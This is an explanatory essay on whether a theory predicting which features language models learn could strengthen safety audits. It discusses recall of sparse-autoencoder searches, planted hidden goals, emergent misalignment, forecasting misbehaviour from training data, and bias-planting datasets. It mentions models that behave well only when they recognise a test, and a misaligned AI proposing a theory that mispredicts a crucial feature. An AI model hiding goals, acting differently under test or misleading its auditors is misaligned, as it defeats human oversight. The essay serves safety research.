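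The most direct test of a feature dictionary is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see whether the model still behaves the same way. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on an 18-layer transformer, using a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the output of part of each layer. With these reconstructions, the model's top prediction matched the original on only about half of the prompts. The test can therefore reveal that a dictionary is missing something, and a better dictionary would do better on it. But even a perfect match could not rule out missing features that none of the test prompts activate.

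## What prediction would add to a safety audit

A safety audit investigates whether a model has dangerous goals, knowledge or dispositions. Auditors who find nothing have to judge how reassuring that is, which is harder than showing the developer something they found. A theory that predicted which features a model learns could show how much a search was likely to miss, suggest what to search for, let developers anticipate a feature early enough to change the training data, or determine whether a finding about one model also holds for the next.

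### Finding a planted goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then had four teams investigate it without knowing the goal. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Barez and colleagues treat the exercise as a proxy task for detecting a hidden goal that nobody planted. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that worked, and nobody had to predict beforehand which features the model had learned.

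Anthropic has also used internal features in a *system card*, the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the steering experiment that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. But according to Barez and colleagues, current tools for reading activations have not clearly helped automated auditing agents, which are language models that choose and run their own tests.

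So auditors can find at least some hidden goals without a theory, but the share they would find is much less clear. If each team with full access had only a 60% chance of success, three teams working independently would still all succeed 22% of the time.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that auditors initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous feature. They search for it and find nothing. Write *p* for the initial chance and *r* for the search's recall, which here means the chance of finding the feature if it is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the feature exists anyway:

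$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such models have the feature. A search with 60% recall misses it in 40 of them and finds nothing in the 900 harmless models, so 40 of the 940 models that pass, or 4.3%, have the feature.

| Recall | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 5% | 95 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.3% |
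| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

Auditors who don't know their recall can't tell which row applies to them. Even with a catalogue of a million features, they can't infer from its size how many features are missing. They could treat every value of recall as equally likely, which gives 5.3%, but that figure would come from their assumption, not from the search.

An average recall for all features could also mislead auditors. Sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features, so one might find 60% of a model's features overall but only 5% of those as rare as the dangerous feature the auditors need to find. Auditors also have to recognise the feature once they have extracted it. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that checks the thousand features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, and misses one that contributes to deception but has a harmless-looking label. If a tool extracts 95% of dangerous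 features and the auditors recognise two-thirds of those, they identify only about 63% of the dangerous features.

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. A second independent search, also with 60% recall, would lower the chance of a missed feature from 4.3% to 1.7%, but a second autoencoder with the same blind spot as the first would not lower it at all.

Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much of the model they examined. This makes the auditors' claim more honest, but it doesn't give their recall, which is the share of the dangerous computations they found. Examining 30% of a model's computations gives 30% recall only if the dangerous ones are equally likely to be anywhere in the model and the auditors would recognise them when they saw them.

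Auditors could try to measure recall by planting many behaviours in models and counting how many they find. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a *model organism*. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easy a behaviour is to find depends on how it was planted. In one comparison, the researchers used a different procedure to generate the training data for the same behaviour. The new models were consistently harder to interpret, though by widely varying amounts, and the ranking of training methods also changed. A team that found 95% of planted goals might therefore do much worse on a goal that arose during ordinary training.

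A theory would be most useful here if it listed every feature that a network must have learned. Auditors could then run their tool and count how many it found. The list wouldn't need to label the features. The eigenvectors that determine a word2vec embedding have no labels, but a researcher could still calculate what share of them an autoencoder recovers. A less complete theory might derive only how many features there are at each level of frequency and strength. Auditors could combine this with their tool's measured success rate at each level to estimate how many features it missed. Greenspan and colleagues' proposed bound would make the count less important, because it would limit how much the missed features could affect the model's behaviour.

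Nobody has a theory of any of these kinds for a large language model, and learning mechanics may not lead to one. Simon and colleagues write that their programme emphasises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. A theory could describe the typical feature very accurately and still give an auditor little information about a rare one.

### A feature nobody was looking for

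A theory that predicts which features a model learns would help auditors more with dangers they haven't thought of than with ones they already suspect. If they suspect that a model is sycophantic, for instance, they can look for sycophancy without a theory, by writing prompts that bring it out and comparing the activations with those on prompts that don't.

*Emergent misalignment* is a good test case because it surprised people. Jan Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on insecure code, and the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how other researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless or unrelated data.

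Researchers at OpenAI later looked for internal features that could explain the change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used a sparse autoencoder to find directions associated with different *personas*, or characters, and checked which had become more prominent in the misaligned models. Barez and colleagues report that such features could sometimes reveal misalignment before behavioural tests did.

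The catalogue was useful once people knew about the effect. But the OpenAI researchers took their directions from the model before fine-tuning, so someone could have already catalogued the relevant direction without knowing that training on insecure code would strengthen it. Auditors who knew only what the fine-tuning data contained might have checked only the code the model wrote.

Researchers can now partly explain why the misbehaviour spreads. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than one misaligned only in the narrow domain, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment is consistent with this. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed over time. No schedule made the model behave much better outside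 finance while fitting the financial data equally well.

Singular learning theory makes this kind of comparison between solutions that occupy more or less volume in parameter space. If researchers had been able to make it before training the model, auditors would have had a reason to test for general misbehaviour. For now it only explains the result after the fact, and it concerns how far a disposition spreads rather than which feature carries it.

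### Forecasting misbehaviour from training data

Reading the training data isn't enough to foresee how it will affect a model. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from an online chemistry forum, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the upvoted answers caused some too.

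In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone could do better before training began. They fine-tuned 17 models on collections drawn from 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. In one question about sycophancy, a user proposes to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer congratulates him. A forecaster had to give the probability that a given dataset would make a given model clearly worse on one of the 16 measures.

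The best language models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast, and some were no better than chance. A more structured method worked better. A language model first investigated the dataset and scored how coherently it encouraged each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined four numbers:

- the score for the misbehaviour in question;
- the highest score for any misbehaviour;
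- how often this misbehaviour had emerged in other training runs;
- how often the target model already showed it.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on the five most capable ones, with new datasets. Given one case in which the misbehaviour emerged and one in which it didn't, the formula ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. It relied almost entirely on the highest score for any misbehaviour. This means that data that strongly encouraged one kind of misbehaviour tended to produce others as well, which fits what we know about emergent misalignment.

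Despite its 80% success rate at ranking, the method would give an auditor only limited reassurance. On a balanced set of cases, about 70% of its yes-or-no forecasts were correct. If it is equally accurate when misbehaviour emerges and when it doesn't, a forecast of no misbehaviour would lower the chance of misbehaviour from about 22%, the rate in the original test cases, to about 11%. The forecasts also cover only fine-tuning on small datasets and the 16 kinds of misbehaviour on the list. Chen and colleagues leave predicting unlisted kinds to future work.

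Their method never looks inside the target model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used the model's activations instead. They studied datasets that appear harmless but give a model a bias, such as a preference for pandas. Keyword searches and GPT-4o both failed to detect the problem. Wang and colleagues ran the examples through the model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations at the last token of each example. They then added a multiple of this average, $\bar h$, to the activations *a* while the model answered test questions:

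$$\tilde a = a + \alpha \bar h$$

If the model now favoured pandas, they predicted that training on the data would also produce a preference for pandas. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
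| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method did well for pandas and the UK, greatly underestimated the change for Reagan, and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also took the best result over a range of values of α, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing the outcome. Their test with code provides little evidence about emergent misalignment. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 41% to 45% after training on insecure code, but to 48% after training on secure code. The method predicted about 45% for both.

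Zhang and colleagues used activations to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. Activations from before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. But they had to fit their statistical model to scores from already fine-tuned models, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide whether to fine-tune.

None of these methods derives a feature from the data, architecture and training rule. Developers can apparently forecast some misbehaviour without doing so, but not well enough to skip the audit afterwards. Barez and colleagues also warn that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs comes from examining saved copies of a model after training had finished.

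### Changing what the model learns

A developer who foresees a problem can remove the data that would cause it. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to filter 1,000 ordinary conversations and trained four models on what remained. In the multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added less misalignment than training on all of it. Results were mixed when filtering was compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random. When an automated auditor held open-ended conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to establish.

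Features from a catalogue can also show what a dataset is likely to teach a model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that most reliably distinguish the better answers from the worse ones. Some of these features are what the developers wanted to reward, while others, such as flattery, are just more common in the better answers. By examining a widely used dataset this way, they found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak.

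The developer can then adjust the reward. If *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, she replaces the reward *r* with

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

where λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a plain one has 1.5, while their flattery scores are 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the rewards become 1.2 and 1.4, and training now favours the plain answer. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested this and three other corrections on Llama-3.1-8B by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts. The corrections substantially reduced the traits in most cases, although deleting individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affected a whole answer.

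*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related method that uses *persona vectors*, directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. Before fine-tuning, developers can flag training examples whose activations along one of these directions are unusually far from the model's own. This can catch examples that a content filter would miss.

These methods provide much of what one might want from a predictive theory, but they use features that researchers have already extracted from a trained model, so they won't flag a trait that isn't among those features. They also need a partly trained model to examine, so they are less useful for choosing the data for a model's first stage of training.

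Developers have had some success removing information they already knew to be dangerous before training. Barez and colleagues describe *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and they resisted 10,000 steps of later training intended to teach it. The developers did not need a theory of features to decide to remove this material.

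A theory could be more useful for foreseeing side effects. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the personal information that was left. An improvement at one stage of training may also be lost at the next. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changes to the early training data made some models better behaved at first, but all four of the study's models still became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

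*Patterning* (2026) comes closest to using a theory for this purpose. It draws on singular learning theory and reverses the usual question of interpretability. A researcher chooses a change in the network's internal structure, then calculates which training examples to give more or less weight to produce it. The paper reports that reweighting the data had predictable effects on the structures that formed. This fits the claims of predictive theorists better than screening data with a catalogue does, but the target so far has been a measurable change in structure, not the absence of a dangerous goal.

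Sometimes a developer can prevent broad misalignment without identifying its cause. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned their narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

### From one model to the next

Developers replace their models often, so an audit is worth more if its findings carry over to new models. It can be uncertain whether they do, as with findings about emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, one from the DeepSeek family and one from the Qwen family, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that smaller models may lack the capacity for it. But Zhang and colleagues observed broad misalignment in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters.

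Different training methods and different standards for "consistent" could explain the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training set-up. It compared eight models and 13 datasets under a single procedure and found that models with the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. A team could not safely rely on any one of these results to tell whether its own next model was at risk.

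Developers can extrapolate from smaller models without knowing why the extrapolation works. Chen and colleagues' forecasts for their five strongest models are one example. Barez and colleagues describe another, in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much sooner the relevant ability appeared. They could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. But a trend can stop holding, and it is hard to tell from a fitted curve where that will happen.

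A theorist can use the theory of how networks learn clock arithmetic to separate findings that should hold in every network trained under the same conditions, such as the order of learning, from those that depend on the random starting weights, such as one neuron's frequency. An auditor would like to make the same distinction for a language model's features. At present she has to search for features again in each new model, although the last audit can suggest where to begin.

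### From months to deception

A sceptic could reasonably object that theorists have so far derived only harmless features. The months, groups and belief states all had a simple structure that theorists knew or could measure, but deception has no comparable structure. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make the listener believe, and word counts don't measure either of these.

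Even deriving a feature for deception from theory wouldn't show whether a model is deceiving its auditor, because that depends on how the model uses its features. A model trained on many novels will probably represent deception, since it needs that feature to process a story about a con artist. As with Llama-3.1-8B and the circle of months, correctly predicting a representation may not reveal how the model computes with it.

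Simon and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. They say a mature theory should provide, among other things, tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for safety work. They also argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter. Knowing those variables might help a regulator decide what to ask for, but it wouldn't show an auditor whether a particular model is safe.

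The better reply to the sceptic is that a theory of harmless features can improve the tools auditors use to look for dangerous ones. Emneby and colleagues used known belief states to show that an ordinary probe can be accurate and still pick out directions the network hardly uses. Their ridge probe did better in both the small network and Llama-2-7B. An auditor testing whether a deception-related feature affects a model's answers could make the same mistake with the ordinary probe, and can now avoid it.

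Tests on known features can also keep auditors from claiming too much when they find nothing. Suppose an audit had a recall of 43%, as the best autoencoder did in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic test. Finding nothing would then lower a 10% chance of danger only to 6%. With a predictive theory, researchers could make the same calculation for features that a network learned in training, though a figure from a small network might not hold for the model under audit.

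## Whether the theory can reach large language models

An auditor would rather derive the features of the model she is auditing than rely on a figure from a small network. Nobody can yet derive the features of a large language model, and Simon and colleagues expect that building up to one will take a long time.

### No formula for text

Theorists had an exact description of the data when they derived the frequencies for clock arithmetic and the fractal for Mess3, but nobody can write down the process that produces English. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data as an open problem.

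People know some regularities in the data that networks learn from. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word appears about one ten-thousandth as often as the most common. Images and sounds have their own regularities, which may partly explain why the same kind of network can learn from such different data. But because Zipf's law holds in a great many languages, a theorist can learn very little from it about what a particular collection of text contains, and can't use it to predict that a model will have a feature for flattery.

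The best reply is that a theorist doesn't need a formula for the data, because she can measure the data and put the measurements into her theory. Karkada and colleagues did this with word pairs. The approach also works for *linearised* networks, which approximate real ones by assuming that the output changes in proportion to any change in the weights. Theorists can accurately predict such a network's average error on new data from the measured structure of the inputs.

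However, researchers have to choose which statistics to measure. Simon and colleagues ask whether networks learn mainly from a small set of statistics, and whether this set differs between models and stages of training. Pair counts were enough for the months example, but may not be for features that depend on context.

### Depth and nonlinearity together

Linearised networks can compute complicated functions, but their internal features don't change during training. Deep linear networks do learn features, but they can only compute linear functions, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. For example, they can't learn to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A language model is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs.

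Theorists have solved some special cases that are nonlinear in both, such as networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, but Simon and colleagues see no unified framework yet. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about networks whose features barely move may explain why training succeeds without explaining how features form. Theorists therefore can't build a theory of transformers by combining existing theorems.

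Physicists can solve the equations for hydrogen exactly, and their approximations for heavier atoms work very well. Many theorists hope to use approximation for large networks too, by treating a large network as an approximation to an infinitely large one, which is often easier to analyse. Simon and colleagues call this idea the *Discretization Hypothesis* and compare it to solving an equation on a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. Nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. It would be false if a network's finite size gave it a general advantage that it could not get any other way. Even if it is true, there may be several infinite networks, because the limit can depend on how fast width, depth and the amount of data grow relative to each other.

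### The neural feature ansatz

Theorists can also look for a simple law in trained networks and explain it later, as Newton explained Kepler's laws. Adit Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed one such law, the *neural feature ansatz*. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer.) UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* illustrates it with a network trained to detect whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The network learns to rely on the upper part of the face and ignore the hair and chin.

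The ansatz measures what matters to a network *f* by its gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which lists how much the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and averaging this matrix over the data gives the *average gradient outer product*. According to the ansatz, the first layer's weights $W_1$ satisfy

$$W_1^\top W_1 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\right]$$

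The left side shows which input directions the first layer amplifies, and the right side shows which directions affect the output. Suppose a trained network computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the right side is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, −3) gives zero, so the first layer should respond to the combination 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ but not to changes along the perpendicular direction (1, −3). Some versions of the ansatz raise the right side to a power, which changes the sizes but not the directions.

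Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but say it often predicts the main directions in the first layer strikingly well. However, it can't predict them from data alone, because the *f* on the right side is the trained network. A researcher has to finish training before calculating either side.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative from first principles. Their theorem covers any matrix *W* that a network multiplies by a list of activations *h*. It assumes that training penalises large weights, with strength λ, and has reached a point where small changes to *W* no longer affect the total loss. At that point, the penalty's pull towards smaller weights exactly balances the pull of the data. Multiplying both by $W^\top$ gives

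$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\big\langle g\,h^\top \big\rangle$$

Here *g* lists how much the loss on an example changes when each activation in *h* changes slightly, and the angle brackets mean an average over the training examples. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on two standard image datasets, the two sides of this formula generally matched better at the end of training than those of the ansatz. They also built cases in which the ansatz is almost unrelated to the true weights while the theorem still holds.

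The theorem also needs the trained network, and a small example shows how much it leaves undetermined. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w* and then by *v*, and is trained to output 1 when its input is 1. Its loss is half the squared error, and λ is 0.1. Training can settle at *v* = *w* with *w*² = 0.9. The output is then 0.9, the error is 0.1, and the formula correctly gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. But a network that has learned nothing, with *v* = *w* = 0, also satisfies the formula, because both sides are zero.

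Researchers can get closer to a prediction with the *recursive feature machine*, an algorithm that contains no neural network. It fits a simple model to the data, uses one of the two formulas to work out which input directions matter, rescales the inputs to emphasise those directions, and fits the model again. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained it on half of the addition table modulo 61. It answered the other half perfectly after a delay like the one in networks that grok. On 120 tabular datasets, its average accuracy was about 85% with either formula, compared with 83.7% for the same simple model without feature learning.

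This procedure starts from the data, so one could treat its output as a prediction of what a network would learn. But the two formulas led to different features for modular addition even though both solved the task, so at most one can match any particular network. Running the algorithm also replaces one training process with another, which is closer to a simulation than a derivation. Applying the theorem to language models is also a problem because developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling.

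### Definitions and meanings

Both formulas describe a measurable matrix, so theorists can test them without agreeing on what a feature is. This is probably the best reply to the lack of an agreed definition. People made useful measurements of temperature long before they agreed on what heat was. The risk is that theorists will predict what they can define, which may not be what auditors need. Simon and colleagues say everyone agrees that feature learning requires at least that a network's activations on a given input change during training. A network could easily meet this condition without having a feature for deception.

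It is hard to describe mathematically what a feature means, but a theorist may not have to. She could derive the feature's direction, and someone else could work out its meaning by reading the texts that activate it. This works only if people can understand what those texts have in common.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the name *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* for the assumption that people can understand what matters in a model's behaviour. In its strong form, the principle is that people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, if they had enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The alternative is that models rely on *alien concepts*, which no explanation could make comprehensible to a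 human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if most of what matters in a model were alien. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and leave others to define the class of systems it covers.

A predictive theory depends less on this principle than a labelled catalogue does. The theory needs the rule that produces features to be simple, but a simple rule can have very complicated results. A theorist might correctly derive a direction and use it to measure a search tool's recall without knowing what the direction means. That wouldn't be enough for an auditor, who could tell whether the direction was dangerous only by observing its effects. The weak form of the principle would give her little reassurance, because the disposition she is looking for might be in the part of the model that people can't understand.

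### When the model writes its own training data

Developers usually train a language model on a fixed body of text first. Later they often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer *y*. Each update changes θ, which changes the answers that the model will learn from next. Nobody can count the word pairs in this text beforehand, because the model hasn't written it yet.

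Such a loop can still be predictable. Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability *p* and a bad one otherwise, with rewards of 1 and 0, and that a single adjustable number *z* sets *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If training follows the average gradient, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p^2(1-p)^2$$

The right side is 0.0625 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.01. A model that gives the good answer 1% of the time therefore improves more than 600 times more slowly than one that gives it half the time, because it rarely produces anything worth rewarding. The starting value of *p* determines the rest of the learning. In a real model, that value comes from earlier training, so theorists would have to understand that stage first. Simon and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as something that solvable models might one day cover.

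Later training may mostly change how a model uses the features it already has. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are nearly linearised during fine-tuning, which would mean that their internal features hardly change. The persona directions that OpenAI's researchers linked to emergent misalignment also existed before fine-tuning. If this is typical, a theory of pretraining could cover most of a model's features. But this evidence may not extend to long runs of reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to behave well only when it recognises a test.

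### Whether different models learn the same features

A theory would be much easier to build if differently trained models learned the same features, and some evidence suggests that they do. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In 2024, the growing resemblance between vision and language models led Minyoung Huh and colleagues to propose the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

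In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of this evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs in two models give unrelated models a positive score if the activations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs tested. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

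Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture no longer went with its own text, and measuring similarity again. They did this many times to find the score τ that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.40 with τ = 0.25, and two large models have a score of 0.50 with τ = 0.45. The large models have the higher raw score, but their corrected score is 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the small models.

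They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with matching text. On a common measure of how similarly two models arrange the inputs overall, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on another measure, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Unrelated models of any width would share only about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Better language models were more similar to the vision models in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

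If this also holds for features, it limits what one theory could predict for every model. Two models could both place January between December and February, while the months form a round loop in one and a long, thin loop in the other. A theorist could predict the neighbours for both but would need to know more about each model to predict the shape. Gröger and colleagues compared language models only with models of images and video, and language models may agree more with each other because they learn from similar text. They also caution that they assess the evidence for convergence and do not prove whether it happens.

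*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement about neighbours doesn't justify the claim that models are converging on a single underlying reality. A predictive theory needs models to learn the same features under similar conditions, but those features don't have to correspond to anything real.

Universality would also help people who want to work without a theory. If every model learned the same features, researchers could carefully catalogue one model's features and look for them in the next. A theory would be most valuable if models differed in ways that followed from their data and training, because one model's catalogue would then be misleading for the next, and a theorist could calculate what had changed.

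### A theory of data or a theory of learning

If very different networks learn similar features, the explanation may lie mostly in their data. Simon and colleagues cite the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which implies that no single learning method can generalise well on completely arbitrary data. Neural networks must therefore succeed because of some structure that real datasets share. An advocate of a theory of data could add that theorists already have sophisticated mathematics for training, but it has explained little about what language models learn, so the missing explanation may lie in the text they are trained on.

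The theorem gives just as much reason to study the learner as the data. After the numbers 1, 2 and 4, one learner might predict 8 because each number doubles, and another might predict 7 because the gaps grow by one. Nothing in the data favours either prediction, so the difference must come from the learners. If the mathematics of training hasn't explained language models, it may not be good enough yet, or there may be no compact explanation to find in either the learner or the data.

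Simon and colleagues reply that theorists need to understand both the data and the network, and the experiment with the deleted month pairs supports them. The circle survived in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions but would have disappeared in much larger ones trained on the same data, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the data alone. For language models, the data are still the larger unknown, because developers know the architecture and learning rule exactly.

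### Smaller targets

A theorist who can't derive all of a model's features can aim for something less.

| Target | What she has to know first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The geometry of a chosen concept | The concept and how its words occur in text | Whether the model has the feature and uses it |
| The order of learning | How strong each pattern in the data is | What each pattern means |
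| Limits on what a model can represent | The architecture and its size | Which features it learns within those limits |

Theorists have made the most progress on geometry, and some of their predictions about it hold approximately in real language models. An auditor could use a predicted shape to recognise that several dictionary entries belong together, but only if someone had already thought of the concept.

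Knowing the order in which a model learns features could help developers decide which copies saved during training to examine. Theorists can derive this order for deep linear networks and some group tasks, but they are far from deriving it for a language model, and can't yet derive even its overall rate of learning. A model's loss falls along a smooth curve, called a *scaling law*, as developers add data, parameters and computation. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict the steepness of this curve in realistic settings. That is a reason to be cautious about expecting a theory to predict when a language model will learn individual features.

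Limits are attractive because some of them hold for any data and any training method. Suppose a model stores *N* features in *d* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *d*, and reads each one linearly so that a feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1. The root-mean-square interference between features is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}$$

The lower limit on interference is 0.5 for three features in a plane, which spacing them 120 degrees apart achieves. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.016. An auditor can't use this limit to show that a dangerous feature is absent, because adding one feature to a million hardly changes it.

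Limits on computation may be more useful. Piotrowski and colleagues used the fact that one attention head can't make negative corrections to explain why some sources need two heads. A similar argument might show that a model can't do some kind of planning in a single pass and has to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor could read.

### How long it would take

Mikhail Belkin, who worked on the neural feature ansatz, told UC San Diego that "technology has outpaced theory by a huge amount". Simon and colleagues point out that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. They still expect researchers to solve the open problems they list, which include a definition of features and a theory of natural data, within the next decade. Even then, someone would have to apply the results to a particular language model. If dangerous systems arrive before that, auditors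 will have to examine them with other methods.

AI systems could help the theory reach large language models sooner. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. Predictive theories should suit this kind of collaboration, because people can check them without trusting whoever proposed them. An AI system could derive what a small network will learn, and a researcher could train the network and compare. This safeguard is weaker for large models, because checking a full list of predicted features would require a complete catalogue of the model's features, which nobody has. A misaligned AI system could propose a theory that holds for every small network but mispredicts a crucial feature of a large one.

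Faster research also doesn't guarantee that theorists will catch up. A theory that would take 20 years at today's pace would take two if AI made research ten times faster. But if AI sped up model development by the same factor, those two years would bring 20 years' worth of new models. Theorists gain ground only if their work speeds up more than model development does, or if developers slow down.

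Some theories would also go out of date sooner than others. A result about a particular architecture loses much of its value when developers replace it, but Shai and Riechers's argument about ideal predictors would still apply. Delays would least affect the use of known features to test search tools, because researchers can already train the small networks it requires.
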